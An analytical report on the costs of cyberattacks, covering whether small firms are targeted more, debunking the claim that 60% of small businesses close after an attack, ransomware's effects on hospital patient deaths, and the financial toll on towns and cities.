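### Are small firms targeted more?

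In Verizon's breach report, 96% of ransomware victims of known size were small or medium-sized, but the report counts any organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees as small, and nearly all organisations are that size. In Britain, 99.4% of employers have fewer than 250 employees, so if ransomware struck employers at random, more than 99% of victims would have fewer than 1,000. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that criminals prefer small firms, although that claim often relies on it, as in Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*.

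Organisations with 1,000 or more employees make up 4% of the victims in Verizon's data but, if other countries have a similar mix of firms, less than 0.6% of employers. Their share of victims is therefore at least about seven times their share of employers. This is a rough estimate, because Verizon collects cases from whichever organisations share them rather than from a random sample.

Surveys cannot directly show whether criminals attack small firms less often than large ones, because the share of firms that identify an attack depends both on how many are attacked and on how many of those notice. In the survey, 42% of micro firms and 69% of large firms identified an attack. If criminals attacked firms of every size equally often, attacked micro firms would be about 61% as likely as large ones to notice. That is plausible for phishing, which reaches almost everyone and which large firms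 often log automatically.

Better detection is a less plausible explanation for large firms' higher reported rates when attacks are hard to overlook, as ransomware is. In DSIT's survey, 7% of large firms and 3% of medium firms reported that ransomware had targeted their devices, against 1% of businesses overall. Some of these attempts may have failed, and large firms are better at recording failed attempts. Claims data avoid much of this bias, since a firm rarely overlooks a loss large enough to claim for. Coalition's policyholders with revenue above $100 million had a claims rate of 5.72%, nearly five times the rate for those below $25 million.

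Large firms therefore probably suffer more attacks per firm, but fewer relative to their size. A company with revenue of $150 million is 30 times as large as one with $5 million but, on these figures, only about five times as likely to make a claim. It has more employees who can be deceived by email and more computers to break into, but it can also pay for better defences.

Ransomware criminals often do not choose victims by size. Verizon describes many of the attacks on smaller organisations as opportunistic. It reports that 38% of victims had compromised passwords or other credentials, and 29% had unpatched flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet. A small firm with such a flaw can become a victim even if the criminals have never heard of it.

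Among firms that noticed an attack, DSIT found no difference by size in the share that suffered a harmful outcome. Small firms are more exposed mainly because a similar loss takes a larger share of their income, and fewer of them have prepared for one. Only 21% of micro firms have a formal incident response plan, compared with 76% of large firms.

### Why other estimates are higher

Security companies also publish surveys, often with more alarming results. *The true cost of cyber attacks*, by the security software company ESET, reports that 53% of UK businesses suffered an attack in the past three years and that attacks cost British businesses £64 billion a year. That would average about £44,000 a year for each of the UK's 1.4 million employers.

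The 53% is not actually high by official standards. If 43% of businesses identified an attack each year, independently of earlier years, about 81% would do so within three years. ESET's respondents probably had something more serious in mind than a phishing email. Definitions matter so much that the official survey alone could support several very different headlines:

| What counts | Share of UK businesses in a year |
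|---|---|
| Any identified breach or attack | 43% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% |
| A breach or attack with a harmful outcome | about 8% |
| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |

Sampling probably explains more of the difference in cost. Of the firms in ESET's survey, 59% held Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security. In DSIT's random sample, 5% of all businesses and 35% of large ones held it. ESET's respondents were evidently far from typical, so extrapolating their costs to the whole economy would be misleading. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is similarly limited as a guide to small firms, because it surveyed 2,158 IT and cybersecurity leaders, and a five-person firm seldom employs one.

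The British government has also published a much higher estimate than its own survey would suggest. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025) estimates that the average "significant" attack, meaning one that cost at least about £500, costs a micro firm £152,766 and a large one £712,349. KPMG based these figures on a database of mainly American incidents. It rejected the survey's cost figures because a sample is likely to miss the most damaging attacks and firms' own estimates are unreliable.

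Both criticisms of the survey are fair, but KPMG's figure for micro firms is still hard to believe as a typical cost. It equals about 30% of the average micro firm's turnover. Among micro and small firms in the survey that reported any cost, the 95th percentile was £8,300. American law requires many organisations to disclose breaches publicly, so the database probably contains many serious incidents and few losses as small as £700. KPMG describes its results as only indicative.

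## Do most small businesses close after a cyberattack?

Very few small businesses seem to close after a cyberattack. The popular claim that 60% close within six months has no known study behind it and is far too high to fit the losses that surveys and insurers have found. A reliable closure rate is hard to establish because small firms often close without explaining why, and many would have closed anyway.

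### How the claim spread

The earliest known version of the claim appeared in a September 2011 Business Insider article by Ramon Ray, who worked for a small-business media company. Ray gave no source. When reporters asked more than five years later, he thought a cybersecurity expert had supplied the figure in an interview but could not remember who, according to Nextgov's *How a Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington* (2017).

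In October 2011 the National Cyber Security Alliance, an American non-profit that promotes online safety, linked to Ray's article in a press release about a survey. The Alliance later included the 60% figure in an infographic and attributed it to the antivirus company Symantec. Symantec told Nextgov that the figure did not come from its research.

In April 2015 Jane LeClair, of a cybersecurity institute at Excelsior College, gave a congressional committee a version of the statistic in which half of small firms closed after a cyberattack. Aguilar (2015), then a US securities commissioner, repeated it in *The Need for Greater Focus on the Cybersecurity Challenges*. In a footnote, he acknowledged that LeClair had cited no source and guessed that the number came from the Alliance's infographic, which he mistook for a study.

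By May 2017, a commissioner of the FTC and an official of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had used the 60% figure in testimony to Congress, and bills in both chambers cited it. The FTC's testimony relied on a Denver Post article, which credited the National Cybersecurity Alliance. Nextgov searched for a study behind the claim and found none. The Alliance took down the infographic and disowned the figure in its *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic*, saying it could not verify the original source.

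This had little effect. Staff of the House Science Committee promised to delete the figure from their bill, though one said it was not "hugely important" to the bill's purpose. Nextgov's *A Fake Cyber Stat Lives On in Congress* (2017) reported that the chairman of the House Small Business Committee repeated the figure at a hearing in July. House members used it several more times in debate before passing the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Analysts Challenge US House Data On SME Cybersecurity*.

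People also attributed the claim to new sources. On an IBM blog, Gross (2018) attributed it to a company called Switchfast Technologies. In 2019 an executive of the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) took a statistic about bankruptcies after data breaches from a US senator's news release and posted it. According to ITRC's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, a former colleague asked for proof, and the executive discovered that the statistic was wrong.

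In 2026 companies that manage other firms' computers were still citing the 60% figure on their homepages and in new reports, according to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026). The insurance seller Thimble instead says that only 60% of small businesses survived an incident that cost less than $100,000, which would mean 40% closed.

### What a 60% closure rate would mean

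Verizon's 2026 breach report counted 7,152 confirmed breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees in the year to October 2025. If each breach hit a different firm and 60% of those firms closed, there would have been about 4,300 closures in that sample alone. This is weaker evidence against the claim than critics often assume, because hundreds of thousands of businesses close every year in a large economy, and another 4,300 spread around the world could go unnoticed.

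British data provide a better test of the 60% figure. In DSIT's survey, 43% of British businesses, including about 600,000 micro and small firms, identified a breach or attack in a year. If 60% of those micro and small firms closed, Britain would lose 360,000 of them a year to cyberattacks, or about a quarter of the total. The number would be even higher because the survey missed firms that had already closed. Official statistics usually show about one in ten British businesses closing each year for any reason.

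Someone could defend the claim by saying that it refers only to serious attacks. The wording gives no such limit, and Peter Singer, a researcher at the New America think tank, told Nextgov that it could cover anything down to a hijacked Twitter account. Narrower definitions do make the result less absurd:

| What counts as a cyberattack | Share of UK businesses affected in a year | Share of all UK businesses that would close |
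|---|---|---|
| Any identified breach or attack | 43% | 26% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 11% |
| A breach or attack with a harmful outcome | about 8% | about 5% |
| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | about 2% |

If most small businesses closed after a cyberattack, attacks would cause nearly a fifth of all business closures, even on the narrowest definition of an attack. The losses are too small to close that many firms. Among micro and small firms that suffered a harmful outcome, half put the cost at £560 or less. Of the businesses that had suffered cyber crimes, 5% reported 100 or more in a year, yet they were still open when interviewed.

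### Counting closures

Adrian Sanabria, a security researcher, has spent nearly a decade looking for firms that closed after security incidents. In *Myths and Lies in InfoSec* (2023), he said the 60% claim had "no basis in reality". In August 2026, he told a conference in Las Vegas that he had documented 35 businesses worldwide that appeared to have closed over a 25-year period primarily because of a cybersecurity incident.

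Most of the 35 businesses had fewer than ten employees and closed within two weeks, according to Rankiteo's *Knights of Old*, a second-hand summary of the talk. All had fewer than 1,000 employees and less than $100 million in revenue. Some closed because customers or regulators no longer trusted them. In 2019, for example, ransomware spread from an IT provider in Oregon to the dental practices it served, and the provider shut down.

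If the list were complete, closure would be very rare. Even if all 35 firms had closed in a single year and were in Verizon's sample, they would make up only 0.5% of its 7,152 breaches. But the list is almost certainly far from complete. The total rose from 26 in Sanabria's speaker biography for BSides Knoxville (2026) to 33 in his biography for BSides Las Vegas (2026), and to 35 by the time of the Las Vegas talk. Thirty-five closures in 25 years is fewer than two a year, so an increase of nine between conferences in the same year probably means he was still finding old cases.

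A public list tends to miss the firms most likely to close. A four-person company rarely issues a statement when it shuts, and a sole trader can simply stop taking work. The list probably also overrepresents quick closures. If a firm shuts two weeks after an attack, the connection is obvious, but if it slowly loses customers and closes a year later, it looks like any other failed business.

The list is broader than the claim in one respect, because it includes incidents that may not have involved an attack. In 2016, for example, a medical transcription service exposed patients' records by setting up a file server incorrectly. It faced a $200,000 lawsuit, and its owner received a lifetime ban from managing businesses in New Jersey.

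MSP Success describes a more informal check, in which its writer asked colleagues in the industry how many of the businesses they had helped recover from attacks had closed as a result. They said none had, though some of them had helped dozens. This does not show that closures never happen, because firms that can afford expert help are more likely to survive and consultants may not hear what happens to former clients. But if 60% of attacked firms closed, the chance that even ten attacked firms chosen at random would all survive would be about one in 10,000.

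### Knights of Old

The British haulage company Knights of Old shows how difficult it can be to say that a firm closed because of an attack. The company was about 150 years old and had 750 employees when ransomware struck. It shut down in 2023. Rankiteo reports that the company was already struggling financially, that it could not recover its accounting files, and that its £1 million cyber insurance policy paid out eight months too late.

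The attack very likely affected when Knights of Old closed, but without it the company might have recovered from its financial troubles or gone under a year or two later. The missing accounts probably made those troubles worse, since a company without them will find it hard to collect what customers owe or persuade a lender to help. A financially healthy company might have survived the same attack, and Knights of Old might have too if its insurer had paid sooner.

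Knights of Old was also a large firm by British standards, and counts as small only under a definition as broad as Verizon's.

Many firms will close soon after an attack by coincidence. If one firm in ten closes each year, about one in 20 closes in any six months. Of the 600,000 micro and small British firms that noticed an attack, about 30,000 would therefore close within six months even if the attacks did no damage at all. The effect of the attacks is the difference between two closure rates:

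closures caused by attacks = attacked firms × (closure rate after an attack − closure rate of similar firms without one)

Researchers would need to compare attacked firms with other firms whose finances were similar before the attack. A company that is running out of money is more likely to close anyway, and it may also stop paying for security, which would make it easier to attack. Company registers record when firms close, but a list of the firms that criminals had attacked would be harder to obtain.

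### What owners expect

Surveys that ask businesses whether they would survive an attack produce much more alarming figures. In Databarracks' *Businesses are expecting catastrophic cyber incidents* (2026), 65% of organisations thought a serious attack could threaten their survival. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, which disowned the 60% claim, now writes in *Your Business Has Been Hacked* that most small businesses say they could not stay open after a major attack. BetaNews' *1 in 5 SMBs could be put out of business* reports a survey by the security company VikingCloud, which found that nearly one in five small and medium-sized businesses would have to close after a successful attack.

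These figures measure what people fear. Someone who hears "a serious attack" may imagine losing every file and a month of sales. They may be right that the firm would not survive that, but few attacks are that bad. Owners may also overlook what they would do in a crisis, such as paying suppliers late, borrowing, or putting in their own savings.

VikingCloud's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Nearly a third of businesses said an attack costing less than $10,000 would close them, but a smaller share expected to close after a successful attack of any size. The businesses' predictions also don't fit the British loss figures well. If a fifth of the businesses that suffered a harmful outcome closed, attacks would account for about one in six of all business closures, which is implausible when typical losses are so small.

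Owners' answers may still reflect how little money small firms keep in reserve. A firm that could not survive a $10,000 loss from an attack probably could not survive losing a major customer either.

### A rough estimate

Insurance claims give some idea of how many firms suffer a loss large enough to threaten them. About 1.21% of Coalition's smaller policyholders claim each year. In Verizon's study of American claims, 78% of those from small firms had a recorded loss, and the costliest 2.5% of losses exceeded 7% of the firm's annual revenue. Multiplying the three gives the share of firms that suffer such a loss in a year:

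0.0121 × 0.78 × 0.025 ≈ 0.00024, or about one firm in 4,200

Across Britain's 1.4 million employers, that is about 330 firms a year. If all of them closed, they would be about 0.3% of the businesses that suffered a harmful outcome, and a smaller share of those that noticed any attack.

A firm that lost 7% of its revenue would not necessarily close. With an 8% margin, that loss is a little less than a year's profit, and insurance would often cover much of it. But some firms would close after smaller losses because they had no cash. Verizon's figures also leave out damage to a firm's reputation, which contributed to several of the closures on Sanabria's list. Uninsured firms may have weaker security, since insurers ask about it before they offer cover. The figures probably miss little of the losses above policy limits, because only about 0.7% of claims in the whole dataset reached those limits.

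The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if the true number of closures were ten times as high, about 3% of firms with a harmful outcome would close, a twentieth of what the 60% claim implies. The estimate also suggests that Sanabria's list misses most closures. If only one in ten of those 330 firms closed, Britain alone would have almost as many closures in a year as he has found worldwide in 25 years.

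Most of the documented cases involve very small firms, but this would be true even if size made no difference to survival, because about four in five British employers have fewer than ten staff. No firm with 1,000 employees appears among the cases, which is better evidence that size matters, because journalists would very likely have reported a closure that large. Size probably does protect companies, since a large one can usually borrow or sell part of its business while it recovers, whereas a firm with six employees may have no money for that week's wages.

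## What happens to patients when a hospital is attacked?

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) finds that when ransomware hits an American hospital, patients already admitted become about a third more likely to die during their stay, or 13 to 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The number of patients the hospital treats falls by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovers within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

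### Comparing attacked hospitals with others

Patients die in hospitals every week, so the researchers had to estimate how many would have died without an attack. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's working paper, an earlier version of the study, describes their method. They used a security company's data and the breach reports that US law requires to list 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021. They recorded the disruption from news coverage. Of these attacks, 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked those hospitals to claims for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The claims exclude people in private Medicare plans.

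To measure disruption, the researchers used an event study, which lines up all the attacks by their starting date and follows each hospital from five weeks before to five weeks after. In simplified form, the model is

Y = α_h + γ_t + λ_τ + δ_τ A_h + ε,

where Y is an outcome such as the logarithm of weekly admissions, and A_h is 1 for an attacked hospital and 0 for a control. The term α_h captures lasting differences between hospitals, γ_t captures what happened everywhere in a given calendar week (such as a wave of Covid-19), and λ_τ captures changes common to both groups in week τ of the comparison. What remains, δ_τ, is the effect of the attack in that week, relative to the week before it began.

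The main control hospitals were in the same state as the attacked hospital but in a different hospital referral region, one of 306 areas within which Americans usually travel for specialist care. Nearby hospitals would have been misleading controls because they take in the patients the attacked hospital turns away. If one hospital lost 20 patients and its neighbour gained them, comparing the two would show a gap of 40.

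As a check, the researchers also compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals that criminals attacked more than five weeks later. Criminals eventually broke into both groups, so whatever makes a hospital a likely victim should matter less. The method also requires that attacks do not tend to start when a hospital is already in trouble, and neither admissions nor death rates in the previous week predicted when an attack would come.

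### Deaths among patients already admitted

To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were in hospital when the attack began with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and whose stays had already ended. The first group would be sicker even without an attack, because sicker patients tend to stay longer and so are more likely to be in hospital on any given date. The same is true at control hospitals, so the researchers could subtract the difference there from the difference at attacked hospitals.

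The appendix to the published study by Neprash and colleagues gives the results with each set of controls. The confidence intervals below are calculated from its standard errors.

| Control hospitals | Baseline deaths per 1,000 patients | Extra deaths per 1,000 | 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the state | 37.4 | 12.7 | 4 to 21 | 34% |
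| Hospitals attacked later | 36.4 | 14.0 | 5 to 23 | 38% |

On these estimates, an attack causes one extra in-hospital death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients present when it starts. The intervals are wide, but both exclude zero. Adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment made little difference, since the unadjusted estimate was already 11.8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

Two large attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, account for some of the statistical strength. Without them, the estimates fall only slightly, to 11.5 and 12.6, but the interval for the first estimate runs from just below zero to 23.

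The choice of control hospitals matters more. The working paper used all eligible hospitals elsewhere in the state and found 7.7 extra deaths per 1,000, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The published version used only those that more closely resembled the attacked hospitals and found 12.7. This is a sensible improvement, because many of the excluded hospitals were small and rural, but the size of the change is a reason not to treat "a third" as a precise figure.

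It is also unclear how much longer the victims would otherwise have lived. In the working paper, deaths within 30 days rose by only 1.7 or 2.9 per 1,000, depending on the controls, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero. Some patients may have been close to death already, or may have died in hospital instead of going home or to a hospice. But the 30-day estimates are too imprecise to settle this, as they are compatible with anything from about 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 12 or 13 more.

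*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neprash and colleagues estimated a total of 69 to 76 Medicare deaths over the six years, about one a month. Dividing those totals by the extra deaths per 1,000 implies that about 5,400 of the Medicare patients they studied were in hospital when an attack began. The death total leaves out younger patients, people in private Medicare plans, and anyone who arrived after the attack started.

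The estimate also amounts to roughly one death for every two attacked hospitals, too few for any single hospital to detect in its own records. One study in Straw and colleagues' review found no difference in mortality between years with and without an attack, but a disruption lasting a few weeks would hardly change an annual death rate.

### Which patients are at greater risk

The working paper found larger effects in two groups. An attack caused about 22 extra deaths per 1,000 Black patients already in hospital, an increase of 62% to 73%. In the 31 most severe attacks, which forced hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay scheduled care, there were 13 to 19 extra deaths per 1,000, an increase of 36% to 55%.

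Neither result appears in the published abstract or appendix, so both are best treated as provisional. The finding for Black patients is plausible, because other research has found that their outcomes worsen more than white patients' when hospitals are overstretched. But it is based on a fraction of a small number of deaths, and the changes to the control group in the published version could have made the effect larger or smaller. Straw and colleagues report that the published study found larger effects among patients in intensive care and those with several illnesses.

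The working paper also reports 4 to 5 more deaths per 1,000 among people who arrived during the first week of an attack. This is weaker evidence of harm, because an attacked hospital changes which patients it accepts.

### How an attack harms patients

Doctors and nurses usually keep working during an attack, but without the systems they use to find out what a patient needs. In the working paper, the number of clinicians providing care did not change noticeably, but revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26%.

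In The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care*, an emergency doctor in Detroit describes a man who received a narcotic meant for someone else after a mix-up with paper records during the 2024 attack on Ascension, a large American hospital group. The man's breathing slowed so much that he needed a ventilator.

Straw and colleagues collected 316 reports of harm or risk to patients, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Some patients needed urgent treatment, such as for strokes or major injuries, while others depended on a digital system for continuing care. At one cancer centre, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63%. Elsewhere, attacks interrupted radiotherapy, and such interruptions can give a tumour time to regrow. Among hip fracture patients at another hospital, the share who developed pressure ulcers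 rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards.

The Reddit posts are hard to verify and cannot show how common each harm is. But official reports also have a serious gap, because staff normally record medical errors on the computers that the attack disabled. Some staff wrote that their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems.

Death rates also don't measure the harm from stolen records. Attackers who broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network, in Pennsylvania, published photographs of breast cancer patients undressed for treatment. In Finland, a criminal stole psychotherapy notes and blackmailed the patients. Straw and colleagues report that this contributed to one patient's suicide.

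A short attack may do little damage. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017, but a researcher stopped it within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, far less than in the American attacks, and finds no rise in deaths. More recent attacks have often lasted much longer. An attack in early 2026 closed the clinics of the University of Mississippi Medical Center for more than 11 days, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed*. Its emergency services stayed open, so the disruption most affected people with appointments, including children with complex conditions.

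### Crowding at neighbouring hospitals

Most patients turned away from an attacked hospital go elsewhere. The working paper found that total emergency visits in the surrounding region did not fall, so other hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced patients. *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware* (Gotkine, 2024) describes a study of eight attacks in California between 2014 and 2020, which also found that emergency visits and admissions fell temporarily at the attacked hospitals and rose at hospitals nearby.

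An attack can also affect the hospitals that take in patients from the ones attacked. In May 2021, a month-long ransomware attack disabled four hospitals in San Diego that handled a quarter of the region's inpatients. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation and whose computers worked normally.

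| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time to a brain scan for suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

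The departments protected their most urgent patients well. People with suspected strokes waited no longer than before for a scan, even though the number of confirmed strokes had doubled. The crowding affected other patients more, and twice as many as before left without seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. The attack may not explain the whole increase, because daily visits were still 10% above their earlier level in the month after it ended, and the study had no unaffected region for comparison.

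Cardiac arrest patients may have fared much worse. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers the same two hospitals over the same 12 weeks. Among people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function in the month before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 in the month after.

In the months before and after the attack combined, 9 of 22 patients had good outcomes, compared with 1 of 22 during the attack. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. But with so few patients, differences in their condition could strongly affect the result, and the study lacked complete data on ambulance journeys and how long each patient's heart had stopped. Longer journeys and crowded wards are plausible causes.

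Neprash and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Across the attacked hospital's whole region, they estimated 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 fewer to 4 more, which makes a large average increase unlikely. For the nearest neighbours alone, which probably take the most displaced patients, the interval runs from 9 fewer deaths to 9 more, so a substantial increase there remains possible.

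The two findings are compatible. Neprash and colleagues' main comparison would not include someone whose heart stopped at home, because that person was not already an inpatient at a neighbouring hospital. The San Diego attack also closed an unusually large part of a city's hospital capacity to ambulances. Finally, a few additional deaths are hard to detect in an average. During the attack, 4 of the 22 cardiac arrest patients survived in any condition, about five fewer than expected from the surrounding months. Five deaths among the 1,722 people whom the two emergency departments admitted that month is a rate of about 3 per 1,000.

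### Rural patients

Ransomware hits rural hospitals less often than urban ones. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) reports that 26% of attacked hospitals were rural, compared with 49% of the others. Those shares imply that about 2% of rural hospitals were attacked between 2016 and 2021, against 5% of urban ones. Attacked hospitals also had higher average annual revenue ($361 million against $222 million) and were more likely to make a profit. Criminals may prefer hospitals that can pay a larger ransom, but large hospitals also give them more ways to break in.

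When an attack does reach a rural hospital, the disruption is similar in size. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* gives the falls in volume in the first week:

| First-week fall in volume | Rural hospitals | Urban hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions | 15% | 17% |
| Outpatient visits | 35% | 22% |
| Emergency visits | 10% | 19% |

*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) identifies distance from other hospitals as the main difference between rural and urban attacks. The nearest hospital that had not been attacked was four to seven times farther away for rural hospitals than for urban ones, in both distance and travel time. If that trip takes ten minutes in a city, the rural equivalent would take 40 to 70 minutes. This may be why emergency visits fell less at rural hospitals, since patients with no other hospital nearby have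 to use one whose systems are down.

A rural patient is therefore less likely to face an attack, but probably in more danger when one happens. Researchers have not yet measured that danger directly. The mortality estimates do not separate rural patients, and a reliable rural estimate would be hard to produce from only about 43 attacked hospitals.

### Attacks on suppliers

Hospitals can also lose essential services when criminals attack a company they depend on. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, which analyses blood tests for several large London hospitals. Without quick results, staff could not match donated blood to patients as usual, and hospitals cancelled operations and transfusions. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. The hospital trust involved said a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in the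 death, so the attack contributed but may not have been enough on its own.

In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American insurers and health care providers, threatened the cash flow of small medical practices. Doctors could still see patients, but many could not bill insurers for weeks. A hypothetical practice that spends $180,000 a month and has $180,000 in the bank would be $90,000 short after six weeks without payment. Insurers would eventually pay most of what they owed, but the practice would have to pay its staff and rent before then.

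### Hospital finances and closures

The working paper estimates that an attack costs an average hospital about $1.5 million in lost revenue, or 0.66% of its annual total. The estimate excludes the cost of investigation, repairs and lawsuits, so like the FBI's ransomware figures, it omits much of the damage. Most American hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits. If a hospital had a 2% margin and its expenses didn't fall, the lost revenue alone would take a third of a year's profit.

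A hospital that is already losing money is less able to absorb such a loss. St. Margaret's Health, in the small town of Spring Valley, Illinois, closed in 2023. It blamed the pandemic, a staff shortage, and a 2021 ransomware attack that had prevented it from billing insurers for months. As with Knights of Old, the attack probably hastened the closure.

A closure would harm patients for far longer than the few weeks that existing studies cover, especially where the next hospital is an hour away. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that the first study of long-term effects on rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients received funding only in 2026. The study will combine Medicare data with a survey of doctors whose hospitals have been attacked.

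## What do attacks cost towns, schools and their residents?

A ransomware attack can cost a large city more than ten million dollars, which may be less than 2% of its annual budget. Small towns have far fewer taxpayers to share such a bill. In places of any size, some residents also lose services or have private records published, and the government's accounts don't include these harms.

### Why local governments are exposed

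Residents cannot go elsewhere for water, emergency dispatch or welfare benefits, so officials are under pressure to restore these services quickly. Many local governments have very few technicians to do this. *Why Small Municipalities Have Become Cybercriminals' Favorite Prey*, a 2026 commentary in Bond Case Briefs, describes a community of 12,000 people with one IT worker, no response plan, no cyber insurance and backups that nobody had tested for a long time. Attackers demanded $350,000, or about $29 per resident. The commentary doesn't name the community, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of what is typical.

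Governments publish contracts, minutes and payments so that residents can check how officials spend public money, but an impostor can use the same documents to learn which contractor is due a large payment. Minnesota's chief information officer also points to the many outside partners and contractors whose systems connect to government networks, according to Castle Work's *Winona County paid $128K ransom after cyberattack; then was attacked again* (2026).

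Larger governments are nevertheless more likely to have a known data breach. The Chicago Fed's *Exposure to Cyber Risk and Inadequate Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024) covers about 90,000 American state and local governments, of which 1,011 had a known data breach by outsiders between 2004 and 2019. In a given year, about 0.07% of the smallest fifth of governments had one, compared with more than 0.4% of the largest fifth. Part of the gap may be because breaches at larger governments get more publicity and smaller governments, like small firms, are worse at detecting theirs.

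### Ransomware in Hamilton, Ontario

Criminals attacked the Canadian city of Hamilton in February 2024 and demanded about C$18.5 million. The city did not pay, but by July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on recovery, including more than C$14 million on outside experts, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025). Even if it had paid the ransom, Hamilton would still have had to spend money investigating the attack and securing its systems.

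Hamilton's insurer rejected the claim because the city had not fully introduced a second login check for its online services. An outside review found the rejection consistent with the policy.

The attack cost Hamilton about C$32 for each of its roughly 570,000 residents. The city spends well over C$1 billion a year, so this was less than 2% of one year's budget.

The City of Hamilton's *Cybersecurity Update* (2024) put the total at C$7.4 million five months after the attack, which was 40% of the total a year later. The later total may not be final, because it covers only costs up to that point and comes from a city staff report, not audited accounts. In November 2026 the credit rating agency S&P was concerned that Hamilton lacked audited financial statements but kept the city's high rating, according to Coleman's *S&P Maintains Hamilton's 'AA+' Credit Rating* (2026).

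Two attacks in Minnesota cost less per resident, but their figures are less complete. St. Paul, a city of about 310,000, refused to pay a ransom in 2025 and spent $2.5 million, or about $8 per resident, on its immediate response, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026). FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack* reports that the state authorised $1.2 million in disaster aid, which spread part of the cost across Minnesota.

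Winona County, which has about 50,000 residents, paid a ransom of $128,539 after an attack in January 2026. Insurance covered about $50,000 and local taxes covered the rest, about $1.60 per resident. The county paid to restore services and protect personal information, but different criminals attacked it again in April.

### A diverted payment in White Lake, Michigan

A single diverted payment can be far larger, relative to a town's size, than the cost of Hamilton's attack. When the township of White Lake sold bonds, the payment went to a hacker instead of the township. The parties cancelled the sale and had recovered about $21 million by August 2025, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Growing Cybersecurity Risks in the Municipal Bond Market* (2025). The underwriter, the firm that buys new bonds to resell to investors, was suing the township for the rest.

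The recovered money alone comes to about $680 for each of White Lake's roughly 31,000 residents. In a city the size of Hamilton, the same sum would be about $37 per resident. Each additional $1 million that stays missing comes to about $32 per resident in White Lake and would be less than $2 in the larger city.

Residents may not have to pay any of this, because the township never received the money and the cancelled sale left it with no bondholders to repay. If the underwriter's lawsuit fails, the underwriter will bear the loss.

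Small towns can lose this much because they occasionally make or receive payments far bigger than their everyday spending. A township building a new town hall may handle more money in one transfer than it normally spends in a year. Its plans and contracts are usually public, so a criminal can find out when to send false bank details.

### Borrowing costs

Data breaches also make borrowing slightly more expensive. *City Hall Has Been Hacked!* (Curti, Ivanov and colleagues, 2023) matched breaches with the prices and interest rates of the affected governments' bonds. Later results from the study, published by the Chicago Fed, show that existing bonds lost about 0.083% of their value within 30 days of a breach, after allowing for wider market movements. Interest rates on new bonds rose by 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points, so a city that borrowed $100 million would pay up to $70,000 more a year.

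The economists estimated the extra interest on all municipal bonds issued between 2004 and 2017 as follows:

0.071% × $1,897 billion × 6.13 years × 9.8% ≈ $809 million

The four terms are the increase in the interest rate, the total amount borrowed, the average time before governments could repay the bonds, and the chance that a borrower was attacked in the year it issued them. That chance is 9.8%, which is high because the figure is weighted toward states and big cities, which borrow the most and suffer the most known attacks. The result is about $58 million a year, or less than 20 cents per American.

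The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the research put the increase at 10 to 13 basis points, according to Scherbina's 2024 discussion of *City Hall Has Been Hacked!*. The estimate applies mainly to states and major cities, because most towns issue bonds too rarely for a before-and-after comparison. An attack could make later borrowing cheaper if it led a government to improve its security.

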